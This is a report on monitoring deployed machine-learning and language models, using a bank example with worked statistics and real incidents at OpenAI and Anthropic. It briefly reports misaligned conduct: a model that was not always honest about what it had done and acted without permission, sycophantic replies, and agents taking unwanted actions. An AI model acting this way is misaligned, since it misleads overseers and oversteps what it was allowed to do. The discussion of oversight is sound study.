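In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers' "vibe checks". The testers were right this time, but the case became public because the release failed. To know whether their unease is a reliable warning, OpenAI would also need to count the times they disliked a version that turned out well.

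Suppose a company makes 100 releases, and 5 of them have a serious fault that the measurements miss. Its testers feel uneasy about 3 of those 5, and also about 19 of the 95 good ones, so only 3 of their 22 warnings are correct. If every warning delays a release long enough to find any fault, the company delays about six good releases for each bad one it catches. This is worthwhile if a bad release does more than about six times as much harm as a needless delay. If the testers were uneasy about only 5 of the good releases, the company would delay fewer than two good releases for each bad one it caught.

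Accounts of the GPT-4o update differ on how specific the internal warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a concern specific enough to test, so it did not have to choose between a vague feeling and hard numbers.

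A sensible rule would require a short investigation when testers feel uneasy about a new version. Testers would write down their concerns, with example replies, before they learned the A/B results. If two testers independently described the same problem, the team would delay the release for a few days to build a test for it. For the April update, the team could have given 200 bad business ideas to the new version and several older versions and counted how often each praised them. A clear increase in the problem would block the release. Otherwise, it would go ahead, but more slowly than usual.

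The company would also record every warning and what happened afterwards, including when it released the version anyway. After a few dozen warnings, it would know roughly how much weight to give them. OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative evidence does not specify how strong that evidence must be, so staff could still argue about the threshold while under pressure to meet a release date.

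### What a stop costs

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it had got worse in two respects. The model was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). In early 2025, OpenAI had used its deception tests mostly to track progress, not to block launches, so the cancellation suggests that its approval process had changed.

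By cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a model that was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness". Nobody will find out how much harm the model would have done, just as the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A company that cancels every doubtful release therefore gets little evidence about whether it is too cautious.

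A narrower release can provide some of that evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff access to a model that could work alone for long periods. The model took unwanted actions that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access.

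In some cases, developers no longer decide alone who gets early access. According to Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s government chaperone*, OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 so that the US government could vet it, and officials reportedly approved preview customers one by one. Tom's Guide's *The Trump administration just quietly changed how OpenAI will launch* reports that a wider release was to follow a few weeks later.

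OpenAI has also adopted a rule for stopping work on its most capable models before release, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A likely violation of a critical security boundary during training or testing triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI went ahead with a release despite doubts.

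Such caution takes computing power and time. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks that summer while it strengthened its safeguards. These measures may be reasonable when a model can break into well-protected computer systems, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra can with the right tools and access. A two-week delay would be hard to justify every time a tester finds an update's tone slightly too cheerful.

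## Detecting that a deployed model has got worse

The surest way to find out whether a model has got worse is to compare its answers with the correct ones, known as ground-truth labels. These labels are often late, expensive or missing, so monitoring teams also use checks that don't need them. Each of these checks relies on an assumption that can fail without anyone noticing.

Suppose the example bank has a second model, which reads the documents that loan applicants upload and works out their monthly income. A credit analyst can check one of its answers in about ten minutes, so the bank can get labels for this model without waiting a year to see whether borrowers repay. Last year the model was right 90 percent of the time, but the mix of documents has changed since then.

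| Document | Share last year | Share this month | Accuracy last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payslips | 50% | 40% | 96% |
| Bank statements | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Tax returns of self-employed people | 20% | 30% | 75% |

### Rules for the data

The simplest checks are rules that every input must satisfy. The bank might require each document to be dated within the last three months, and each income to be a positive number below 50,000 a month. It might also set a limit on the share of unreadable uploads. Naveed and colleagues describe tools that learn such rules from past data. Rules need no labels, and a broken rule usually shows which field is faulty. Such rules would protect the bank's loan model if a supplier switched from yearly to monthly incomes.

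A value can satisfy every rule even though its meaning has changed. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from lending. A model treats people with more than two credit enquiries in two months as risky. A new lender enters the market and runs credit checks on the whole population for its advertising, which adds an enquiry to everyone's record. The model then rates many people as riskier, although nobody's risk has changed. A comparison with last year's data would show the jump in enquiries, but someone who knows the market has to interpret it.

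### Comparing distributions

The population stability index uses each group's current share, P, and its baseline share, q:

index = sum over groups of (P − q) × ln(P / q)

Payslips contribute (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4 / 0.5) = 0.022, bank statements contribute 0, and tax returns contribute 0.041, so the index is about 0.06. As a rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one.

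A chi-squared test compares the number of cases in each group with the number expected from the baseline. If the bank received 1,000 documents this month, the result is

(400 − 500)² / 500 + (300 − 300)² / 300 + (300 − 200)² / 200 = 20 + 0 + 50 = 70

If the mix of three groups had not changed, chance would produce a value above 6 in only about one month in 20, and practically never a value of 70, so the mix has certainly changed.

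The two results do not conflict, because the index measures only the size of a change, while the chi-squared value also grows with the number of cases. Multiplying the index by the number of cases gives roughly the chi-squared value, here 63. With only 50 documents in the same proportions, the chi-squared value would be 3.5, and the bank could not rule out chance.

With very large numbers, a test can detect changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues consider a bank whose customers go from 50 percent men to 50.5 percent, in samples of 100,000. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, another common method, rejects the idea that nothing has changed, with a p-value of 0.15 percent. This test suits quantities such as income. For every income level, it compares the share of people below that level then and now, and takes the largest gap:

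D = largest value of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

If 60 percent of applicants used to earn less than 3,000 a month and 52 percent do now, D is at least 0.08. With 1,000 new cases and a much larger baseline, chance produces a gap above about 0.04 only one time in 20. The test does not suit the bank's document types, because they have no natural order.

Du Pisanie and colleagues propose an alternative that large samples do not inflate. It divides each group's change by the spread expected for a single case, then averages the results, weighted by baseline share. For the bank's documents this gives 0.15, above their suggested threshold of 0.1 for a practically significant change. The same shift is therefore minor by one rule of thumb and important by another, and neither rule depends on what the bank uses the documents for.

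Dolin and colleagues note that some tests for changes in a model's inputs are better than others at finding changes among rare values, and that tests on data with many features can need large samples. Even a perfect test of the inputs would not show whether the model's accuracy had fallen.

### Accuracy on labelled cases

The bank's analysts check 400 of this month's documents, chosen at random, and find that the model read 348 correctly, or 87 percent. The 95 percent interval for its true accuracy is

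0.87 ± 1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13 / 400)

or roughly 84 to 90 percent. The old figure lies just inside this interval, so the fall is not established.

The evidence that accuracy has fallen is borderline, and its strength depends on how precisely the bank knows the old figure. If last year's accuracy was exactly 90 percent, chance would produce a result this low only about 2 or 3 times in 100, and the fall would be significant in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. If the old figure also came from 400 documents, it could be off by about 3 points, and chance would produce a gap this large about 9 times in 100.

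To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from a known 90 percent to 87 percent, with a one-sided 5 percent test, the bank needs about 670 labels:

((1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.87 × 0.13)) / 0.03)² ≈ 670

The number 1.645 comes from the 5 percent significance level, and 0.842 from the 80 percent chance of detecting a change. At ten minutes a document, one analyst would need about three weeks to review the sample. If the old figure comes from a sample of the same size, each sample needs about 1,400 documents.

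An analyst who suspects that the model has got worse on one type of document can reduce this work by checking only that type. Suppose the tax office has redesigned its form, and the analyst suspects that the model now reads only 65 percent of tax returns correctly, down from 75 percent. Tax returns make up 30 percent of documents, so this would lower overall accuracy by 3 points, and the bank would need to check nearly 800 random documents to have an 80 percent chance of noticing. If it checked only tax returns, it would need about 125 for the same chance.

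If the analyst is wrong, however, the bank learns nothing about payslips from those 125 labels. It should therefore use part of its labelling budget on randomly chosen documents, which can reveal faults nobody suspected. It also has to keep the two samples apart, or weight the results by how common each document type is, because a sample full of tax returns makes the model look worse than it is. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) proposes software for tracking gradual changes and using a small number of extra labels.

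Software can also search hundreds of slices that no analyst would have time to examine, but it will flag some by chance, as with the bank's 200 daily checks. Someone has to decide which flagged slices deserve another round of labels, and knowing about a new tax form helps them choose.

For the loan model, the bank's main constraint is the wait for borrowers to default, rather than labour. It needs only about 380 loans for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the default rate from 5 to 8 percent, and it makes that many in little more than a day.

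Even when outcomes are known promptly, changes in a model's measured performance need interpretation. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, studied models that predict which American homeowners will pay off their mortgages early, an outcome known every month. Such models are commonly measured by the AUC, the probability that a loan that ends early gets a higher score than one that does not. Xu simulated each month using its actual loans and the actual number that ended early, but drew at random which loans those were, holding the link between scores and outcomes fixed. For a model retrained every January, the simulations reproduced 78 percent of the variance in the monthly AUC from 2004 to 2015 and 70 percent from 2016 to 2025, with wide margins of error (57 to 100 percent and 48 to 100 percent, respectively). Much of the monthly change in a lender's AUC may therefore occur without any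 change in the link between scores and outcomes.

Xu therefore monitored the overall level of early repayment separately from its link with the scores. If only the level changes, perhaps because interest rates have dropped and many people refinance, the lender can adjust all the predictions together. If the link weakens, the lender needs to review the model. For a model last trained in 2015, one test detected a change in the link in April 2018. Another test, which checked whether the link had fallen below a set limit, never raised an alarm. Both tests worked as designed, so the lender has to decide whether it wants alerts for any change or only for a large one.

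### Estimating accuracy without labels

The bank could have predicted most of its 3-point fall without checking any documents. If the model reads each type as well as it did last year, its accuracy on the new mix should be

0.4 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.75 ≈ 0.88

The analysts' 87 percent fits this explanation well. The model may read each type of document as well as it did before, but receive more of the type it reads badly. It has always misread a quarter of self-employed applicants' documents, and there are now more such applicants. Whether to call this a decline is a matter of judgment for the bank.

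This method, importance weighting, also works with finer groups or with a continuous weight for each case. Another method uses the model's own confidence. If the model gives each answer a probability of being right, the average of those probabilities estimates its accuracy:

estimated accuracy = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_M) / M

This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90 percent of the time. Neural networks tend to be overconfident. Engineers often correct this by dividing the network's raw outputs by a number, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. They choose the temperature that makes average confidence match accuracy on a set of labelled cases.

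A single temperature can give the right average while leaving the model overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, correct each class separately and combine several measures of confidence. In tests on six tasks in 6,572 settings, their method reduced the estimation error by 43 percent in real-world classification. The tests mainly covered changes in how images were taken, such as the use of a different scanner, which do not alter the right answers.

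Calibrated probabilities can also be used to estimate errors in cases whose labels never arrive. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives the formulas for estimating the number of each kind of error from these probabilities. If the loan model refuses 1,000 people whose average probability of default is 30 percent, about 700 of them would have repaid. But the bank cannot check the 30 percent figure without lending to some of the people the model refuses.

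Concept drift breaks all of these estimates, because they take the relation between inputs and right answers from old labelled data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume that P(Y | X) "remains unchanged".

Suppose a new lending rule says that overtime pay no longer counts as income, and that a quarter of payslips include overtime. The payslips look the same as before, so the model's confidence stays the same. Its accuracy on payslips drops from 96 to about 72 percent, but no label-free estimate of accuracy changes. The analysts would find the fault in their first afternoon of checking. Anyone who had read the new rule and knew what the model does could have predicted the drop.

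In *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications*, Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues (2025) report that two detectors using no labels after release achieved F1-scores of 0.80 to 1.00 in two wireless-network tasks. The F1-score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real drifts found, and 1 is perfect. In their setting, accuracy declines as the inputs drift, so unlabelled data contain signs of the problem, whereas the overtime rule leaves none. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) states more generally that estimating performance without labels is feasible only under additional constraints on what can change. Software that makes such estimates cannot confirm from unlabelled data that the constraints hold.

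### Tests that allow repeated looks

An ordinary statistical test assumes that the team checks the data once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but monitoring teams check again every week. If the bank tests a fresh sample each week at the 5 percent level, and the model never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 percent. If each test instead uses all the data collected so far, the samples overlap, so the chance of a false alarm rises more slowly.

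Sequential tests solve this by keeping a running score that the team can check at any time. One version works like a series of bets against the claim that the model is still at least 90 percent accurate. The bank starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 0.87 / 0.90, or about 0.97, for each correct answer and by 0.13 / 0.10, or 1.3, for each wrong one. If the claim is true, the score does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The bank can therefore check the score after every document and raise the alarm if it reaches 20, with at most a 5 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm.

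After 348 correct and 52 wrong answers, the score is about 6, which is some evidence of a fall but not enough. The score will reach 20 after roughly 650 documents if the true accuracy is 87 percent, or after about 120 if it has dropped to 80 percent. The bank does not have to guess the size of the fall before it starts monitoring.

This calculation treats 90 percent as a fixed standard. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, allow for an uncertain starting point and for a tolerated decline. Their method raises an alarm when

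lower limit on the current error rate > upper limit on the old error rate + tolerance

The lower limit is valid for all looks at the data simultaneously. In one simulation, 1,000 labelled cases left an uncertainty of about 2.5 points in the old error rate, and the tolerated rise was 5 points. With the same settings and an old error rate of 10 percent, the bank would get no warning until the data showed with confidence that the error rate exceeded 17.5 percent. A fall in accuracy from 90 to 87 percent would count as harmless because it is within the 5-point tolerance.

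Choosing how large a drop in performance to tolerate requires a judgement about its consequences. For medical AI, Dolin and colleagues define the tolerance as the smallest drop that matters clinically. They also test for changes in the data separately from drops in performance, so that a hospital does not retrain a model merely because its patients have changed.

People sometimes misjudge which changes in the inputs will harm a model's performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits and tracked the errors of a neural network trained on clean ones. Moving the digit to one side, arguably the least troublesome distortion to the human eye, increased the network's errors most, while several distortions that looked worse had little effect. This is a good reason to base alarms on measured errors rather than an expert's impression of the inputs.

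True labels are still the bottleneck, and Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, stretch a small supply of them. A second model provides provisional labels for many unlabelled cases, and the true labels correct its bias:

estimated error = provisional error on unlabelled cases + (true error − provisional error on labelled cases)

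At the bank, a second model might flag errors in 15 percent of 5,000 unlabelled documents. On the 400 documents that analysts checked, it flags errors in 16 percent, while the analysts find them in 13 percent. The estimate is therefore 15 + (13 − 16) = 12 percent. A bad second model makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still right on average, provided that the labelled documents are a random sample of the same stream.

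Zhang and colleagues tried this on a language model answering exam-style questions, with one true label and 15 unlabelled questions at each step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the model's average error passed the tolerated level at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, and true labels alone raised it at step 530. Using several thousand provisional labels therefore reduced the number of true labels needed by about 30. A stronger labelling model, GPT-4.1, brought the alarm forward to about step 450. By default, the experiments allowed up to a 25 percent chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have delayed the alarm further.

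The delay is partly because the method averages errors from the first day onwards, so a long good record hides a recent decline. A team can instead start a new test every month and respond to whichever raises an alarm first, but it then loses the guarantee that a false alarm will probably never happen. Monthly tests at the 5 percent level instead guarantee that false alarms come at least 20 months apart on average.

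Sequential tests can also fail if the cases are less independent than the tests assume. If one large employer changes the layout of its payslips, the model may misread 50 of them in a row for the same reason. A test that treats these as 50 independent errors will overstate the decline. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) warns of such dependence in systems that adapt while in use, where the adaptation can amplify it. An engineer who recognises the employer's name in the log can count the 50 errors as one.

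### Language models as judges

There is no list of right answers for a chatbot that answers customers' questions about loans. "Can I pause my payments?" has many good replies and many bad ones, and two competent analysts may disagree about some of them. Checking each reply takes a person several minutes, so companies often use another language model to judge whether replies are acceptable.

Such a judge makes two kinds of error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe them by the judge's sensitivity, the share of good replies it accepts, and its specificity, the share of bad replies it rejects. The share of replies that the judge accepts is then

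accepted = sensitivity × good + (1 − specificity) × (1 − good)

A judge with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 70 percent accepts 84 percent of a chatbot's replies when 90 percent of them are good. If the share of good replies falls to 87 percent, the judge accepts 82.2 percent. The fall of 3 points therefore shows up as a fall of 1.8 points, which is harder to distinguish from chance. If only half of the replies were good, the judge would accept 60 percent and make the chatbot look better than it is.

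To correct the result, people label a sample of replies, and the company uses it to estimate the judge's two error rates:

good = (accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the judge above, (0.84 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) gives the true 90 percent. But the error rates are estimates too. If the bank's analysts label 200 random replies to calibrate this judge, the corrected figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, however many replies the judge then scores. If the bank instead counted the good replies among those 200 and didn't use the judge, the margin would be about 4 points. When 90 percent of replies are good, a judge has to be right on about 93 percent of both good and bad replies before the corrected figure is more precise than the analysts' count.

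Lee and colleagues tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two replies. None reached the necessary standard, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini passed on an easier set of tasks, so stronger judges will probably pass on more tasks.

The bank can also calibrate a judge once and use it every week, an advantage for monitoring that a comparison on a single sample leaves out. The correction still works if the share of good replies changes, but not if the judge's error rates change, and a new version of the chatbot can change them. Suppose the new version writes more polished replies that are no more accurate, and the judge now accepts 95 percent of the good ones. It accepts 88.5 percent of all replies, and the old correction turns this into an estimate that 97.5 percent are good. The bank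 would wrongly conclude that quality had improved by 7.5 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such an error in practice. The study compared two language models on exam questions and measured the judge by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. Using the same correction for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model before trusting a comparison. So whenever the bank changes the chatbot, it needs fresh human labels before it can trust a comparison with the old version.

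The human labels also have limits. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on which replies are good, or have a procedure for settling disagreements. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes a way to reduce judges' biases, but acknowledges that the method inherits the limitations of the human preferences used for calibration. If the bank's analysts favour long, friendly replies, a well-calibrated judge will favour them too. It helps to replace "Is this a good reply?" with narrower questions, such as whether the reply states the bank's terms correctly and whether it promises something the bank does not offer. Someone who knows lending has to write those questions.

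### Agents and variable outputs

Generative models often give different answers to the same input, as Rao and colleagues note. If the chatbot explains a payment pause correctly in eight attempts out of ten, a single test will usually miss the problem, so the bank has to ask important questions repeatedly and estimate how often the answers are wrong. If the chatbot looks up documents before it answers, Naveed and colleagues recommend measuring the search separately from the writing, because a poor reply may come from a missing document or from a misreading of the right one.

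Checking only whether an agent's result is correct can miss an unsafe step, such as opening another customer's file while refunding a fee. Naveed and colleagues list other faults that this can miss, including endless loops and unnecessary tool use. In their review, every source on monitoring how agents carry out tasks came from outside the academic literature.

Software can count an agent's steps, compare them with last month's and block forbidden actions. But if the average task now takes 14 steps instead of 8, the agent may be repeating itself, or customers may be asking for harder tasks. To find out, someone has to read the logs. If that takes half an hour per task, the 670 labels needed to detect a 3-point fall take one expert about nine weeks, rather than the three weeks needed for the income documents. Labelling every step does not solve this, because the steps of one task depend on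 each other, and an agent that misunderstands a request at the start may get all 14 wrong.

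## Finding the cause of a fault and choosing a response

When an alert arrives, the engineer on call knows that a measurement has moved, but not why. Suppose the example bank's loan model normally gives each day's applicants an average default risk of 5 percent. One Tuesday the average is 7 percent, and the monitoring software sends an alert. The engineer has to decide whether to investigate and, if so, find the cause, repair the fault and limit the harm in the meantime. These steps overlap, because the bank can often limit the harm before anyone knows the cause.

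### From alert to repair

One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that about 90 percent of alerts required no immediate action, and remembered only one in years that had been worth getting up for at night. Experienced engineers still preferred to look through alerts themselves rather than silence them, because even a false alarm can be informative to someone who knows how the system usually behaves. Newcomers lack this knowledge. At a large advertising company they "freak out in the first 2 rotations", so they shadow a colleague until they recognise the patterns. The company was also working on a model that would take into account how often engineers had acted on each type of alert before showing them another. This could save a lot of time, but it would copy the engineers' habits, including ignoring a type of alert that has only now become important.

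The bank's engineer first checks whether chance could explain the rise. The bank receives 500 applications a day, and the scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, so chance moves the daily average by about 0.2 points (5 / √500). A rise of 2 points is therefore real, though it might be harmless if riskier people have started to apply.

Next, the engineer compares slices. Applications from branches and the website still average 5 percent, but the fifth that come through the phone app average 15 percent, which accounts for the whole rise (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7). Six of the 18 engineers in the interviews described working this way.

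The same method can narrow down a fault in a chatbot. In 2025, OpenAI's models started to mention goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of all other responses. OpenAI traced the habit to that personality's training, in which a reward signal had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures.

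A slice shows where the fault is, and a list of recent changes may show what caused it. The bank's release log lists an update to the phone app on Monday evening. But many relevant changes happen outside the organisation's software and don't appear in such a log. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, gives hospitals a checklist of changes in technology, patients and behaviour. For example, surgeons' ink marks can affect a model that classifies skin lesions. According to the letter, clinicians should report such changes because technical staff may not know about them.

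The engineer then opens ten applications from the app. One lists a nurse's time in the current job as zero months, although the nurse's payslips show 20 years at the same hospital. The update had removed that question from the form, and the bank's software fills blanks with zero. The data rules did not catch this because zero is a permitted value.

Past bugs are only a limited guide to new ones. A few types came up in several interviews, such as swapping the labels of two classes, but most were one of a kind. One engineer forgot to remove apostrophes from a language model's input. Another found that the value used to fill in missing data had become corrupted. The symptoms were more alike than the causes. A common symptom was a large gap between accuracy in tests and accuracy right after release. An engineer who worked on self-driving cars recommended making the data easy to look at, because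 people investigate more when it takes less effort. That engineer's team had once swapped two variables in its training code. Training accuracy was high, and the engineer thought nobody would have found the mistake without "someone just curiously reading the code".

As soon as the slices point to the app, the bank can send the app's 100 applications a day to loan officers. Reviewing them takes 50 hours of work a day, at half an hour each, but customers who apply through the branches or website notice nothing. Rolling back the loan model would not help, because the model has not changed. To fix the fault, the bank has to restore the question in the app. It also has to rescore everyone who applied through the app since Monday evening, reconsider those it refused, and lower the rate for anyone it overcharged.

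At several companies in the interviews, the on-call engineer ended the shift by writing an incident report on the main problems and how the team had fixed them. Later engineers can use these reports to judge whether a similar alert needs action. A report can also lead to a better check. A rule that checks only for zero months in a job may never catch another fault, since this bug was probably one of a kind. Comparing every input across the app, website and branches would also catch related faults.

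### Three bugs at once in August 2025

Faults are harder to trace when several occur together. In early August 2025, users began complaining that Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, was giving worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company could not at first distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after complaints became more frequent, and found three separate bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

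The first began on 5 August, when a routing error sent 0.8 percent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed work among its servers made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

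The second bug came from a wrong setting that Anthropic released on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to text that made no sense in context, so some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply.

The third came from an attempted repair. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, a word or part of a word, and the software then picks one. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token when running on Google's TPU chips, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed to be the root cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. With the workaround gone, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results.

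Anthropic gives several reasons why its monitoring missed this. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the test scores, which were already noisy, barely changed. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a change that looked routine.

The first bug would have been hard to detect even with good tests, because it affected only a small share of requests. Suppose 90 percent of normal requests get a good answer, but only 60 percent of misrouted ones do. The table shows how many graded answers a team would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall in good answers, using the same one-sided 5 percent test as for the bank's documents.

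| What the team grades | Fall in quality | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| All requests, with 0.8% misrouted | 0.24 points | about 97,000 |
| All requests, with 16% misrouted | 4.8 points | about 270 |
| Misrouted requests only | 30 points | about a dozen |

An engineer who suspected the routing could have confirmed it in an afternoon, but only by knowing which requests to look at.

The different symptoms helped engineers separate the bugs. Foreign characters in an English reply suggest a fault in how the software picks tokens, and Anthropic rolled back the faulty setting on 2 September. The bug in the shortcut was harder to pin down because it depended on unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were running. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Engineers reproduced the bug in a short piece of code that gave correct results on an ordinary processor, which suggested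 that the fault was in the software for the TPU chips.

Anthropic's engineers confirmed that the bug affected the model Haiku 3.5 and rolled that model back on 4 September. Users' complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with the same bug, so they rolled it back on 12 September. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too as a precaution. The routing fix was ready on 4 September but did not reach all of Anthropic's own platforms until 16 September.

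Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live systems. It also said that specific examples from users had helped to isolate the bugs.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Users complained again in March and April 2026, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product.

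| In effect | Change | Effect on users | Why the checks missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code spent less effort on reasoning by default, to answer faster | It seemed less intelligent | Tests showed a slight decline, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| 26 March to 10 April | The software deleted old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug made it do so again at every later turn | It was forgetful, repeated itself and used up people's usage limits faster | The bug affected only resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce |
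| 16 to 20 April | A new instruction limited most final replies to 100 words, and text between actions to 25 | It wrote worse code | Weeks of testing had shown no decline |

The first two changes overlapped, and the third came six days after Anthropic had fixed the second. Because they affected different users at different times, together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. The service that other companies' software uses to reach the models was working normally, so Anthropic could immediately rule out the models and conclude that the fault was in the software around them.

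Anthropic reduced the default reasoning effort as a deliberate trade-off, and better fault detection would not have prevented the change. The company knew that quality would fall slightly but misjudged how much users would mind. It added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most people kept the new default, and after more complaints the company restored the old default.

The deletion bug took over a week to find. It had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic staff. Even engineers who tried the public version of Claude Code missed it, because a change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions.

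Engineers looked for the third cause by removing lines from the system prompt and measuring the effect of each, a method called ablation. They also ran a broader set of tests than they had before the release. One test showed a 3 percent drop, and Anthropic immediately withdrew the instruction.

Some users had collected their own detailed evidence. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had moved from researching first to editing first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. A monitoring team could track this without labels by counting how many files the agent reads before each edit. The head of the security company TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47 percent drop in code quality (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). That is far more than the 3 percent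 in Anthropic's test, but the test measured only the effect of the prompt, and TrustedSec's figure also covered defects and unfinished tasks.

Nolan also writes that Anthropic initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users felt "gaslit" and cancelled their subscriptions. A company investigating complaints has to expect most of them to turn out to be ordinary variation, but it can lose customers' trust and help if it tells them that before the investigation is finished.

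AI can already do part of this diagnosis. When Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the code changes that had caused the trouble, along with the related code, the model found the deletion bug that human reviewers had missed, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. However, the engineers already knew which changes were faulty, and the result does not show how many false warnings Opus 4.7 would raise about good code.

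OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to help run evaluations and analyse data when it investigated complaints that Codex had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team blamed several small faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, having found no large problem that explained a steady decline. An engineer who stops at the first plausible cause would miss most of what went wrong in a case like this.

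### Rollback, fallback and other responses

A team can often restore a service without repairing the underlying fault. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) studied severe incidents in a very large language-model service and found that operational measures or automatic recovery resolved most of them without code changes. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. Both studies used recorded incidents, so they could not include a decline that nobody had noticed.

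The table compares six responses. The times are rough, and they assume that the organisation has prepared for each response in advance.

| Response | Speed | Can the team undo it? | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | Minutes to a day | Yes | Users lose the new version's improvements |
| Fallback to a simpler model, a rule or people | Minutes | Yes | Answers are usually less accurate, slower or more expensive |
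| Filter on the output | Hours | Yes at first, less easily later | The filter blocks some good answers, and the fault remains |
| Changed threshold | Minutes | Yes | Fewer false alarms mean more missed cases, and the reverse |
| Retraining | Hours to months | Only if the team keeps the old version | The new model may learn from corrupted data or have new faults |
| Shutdown | Minutes | Yes | Everyone loses the model's correct answers too |

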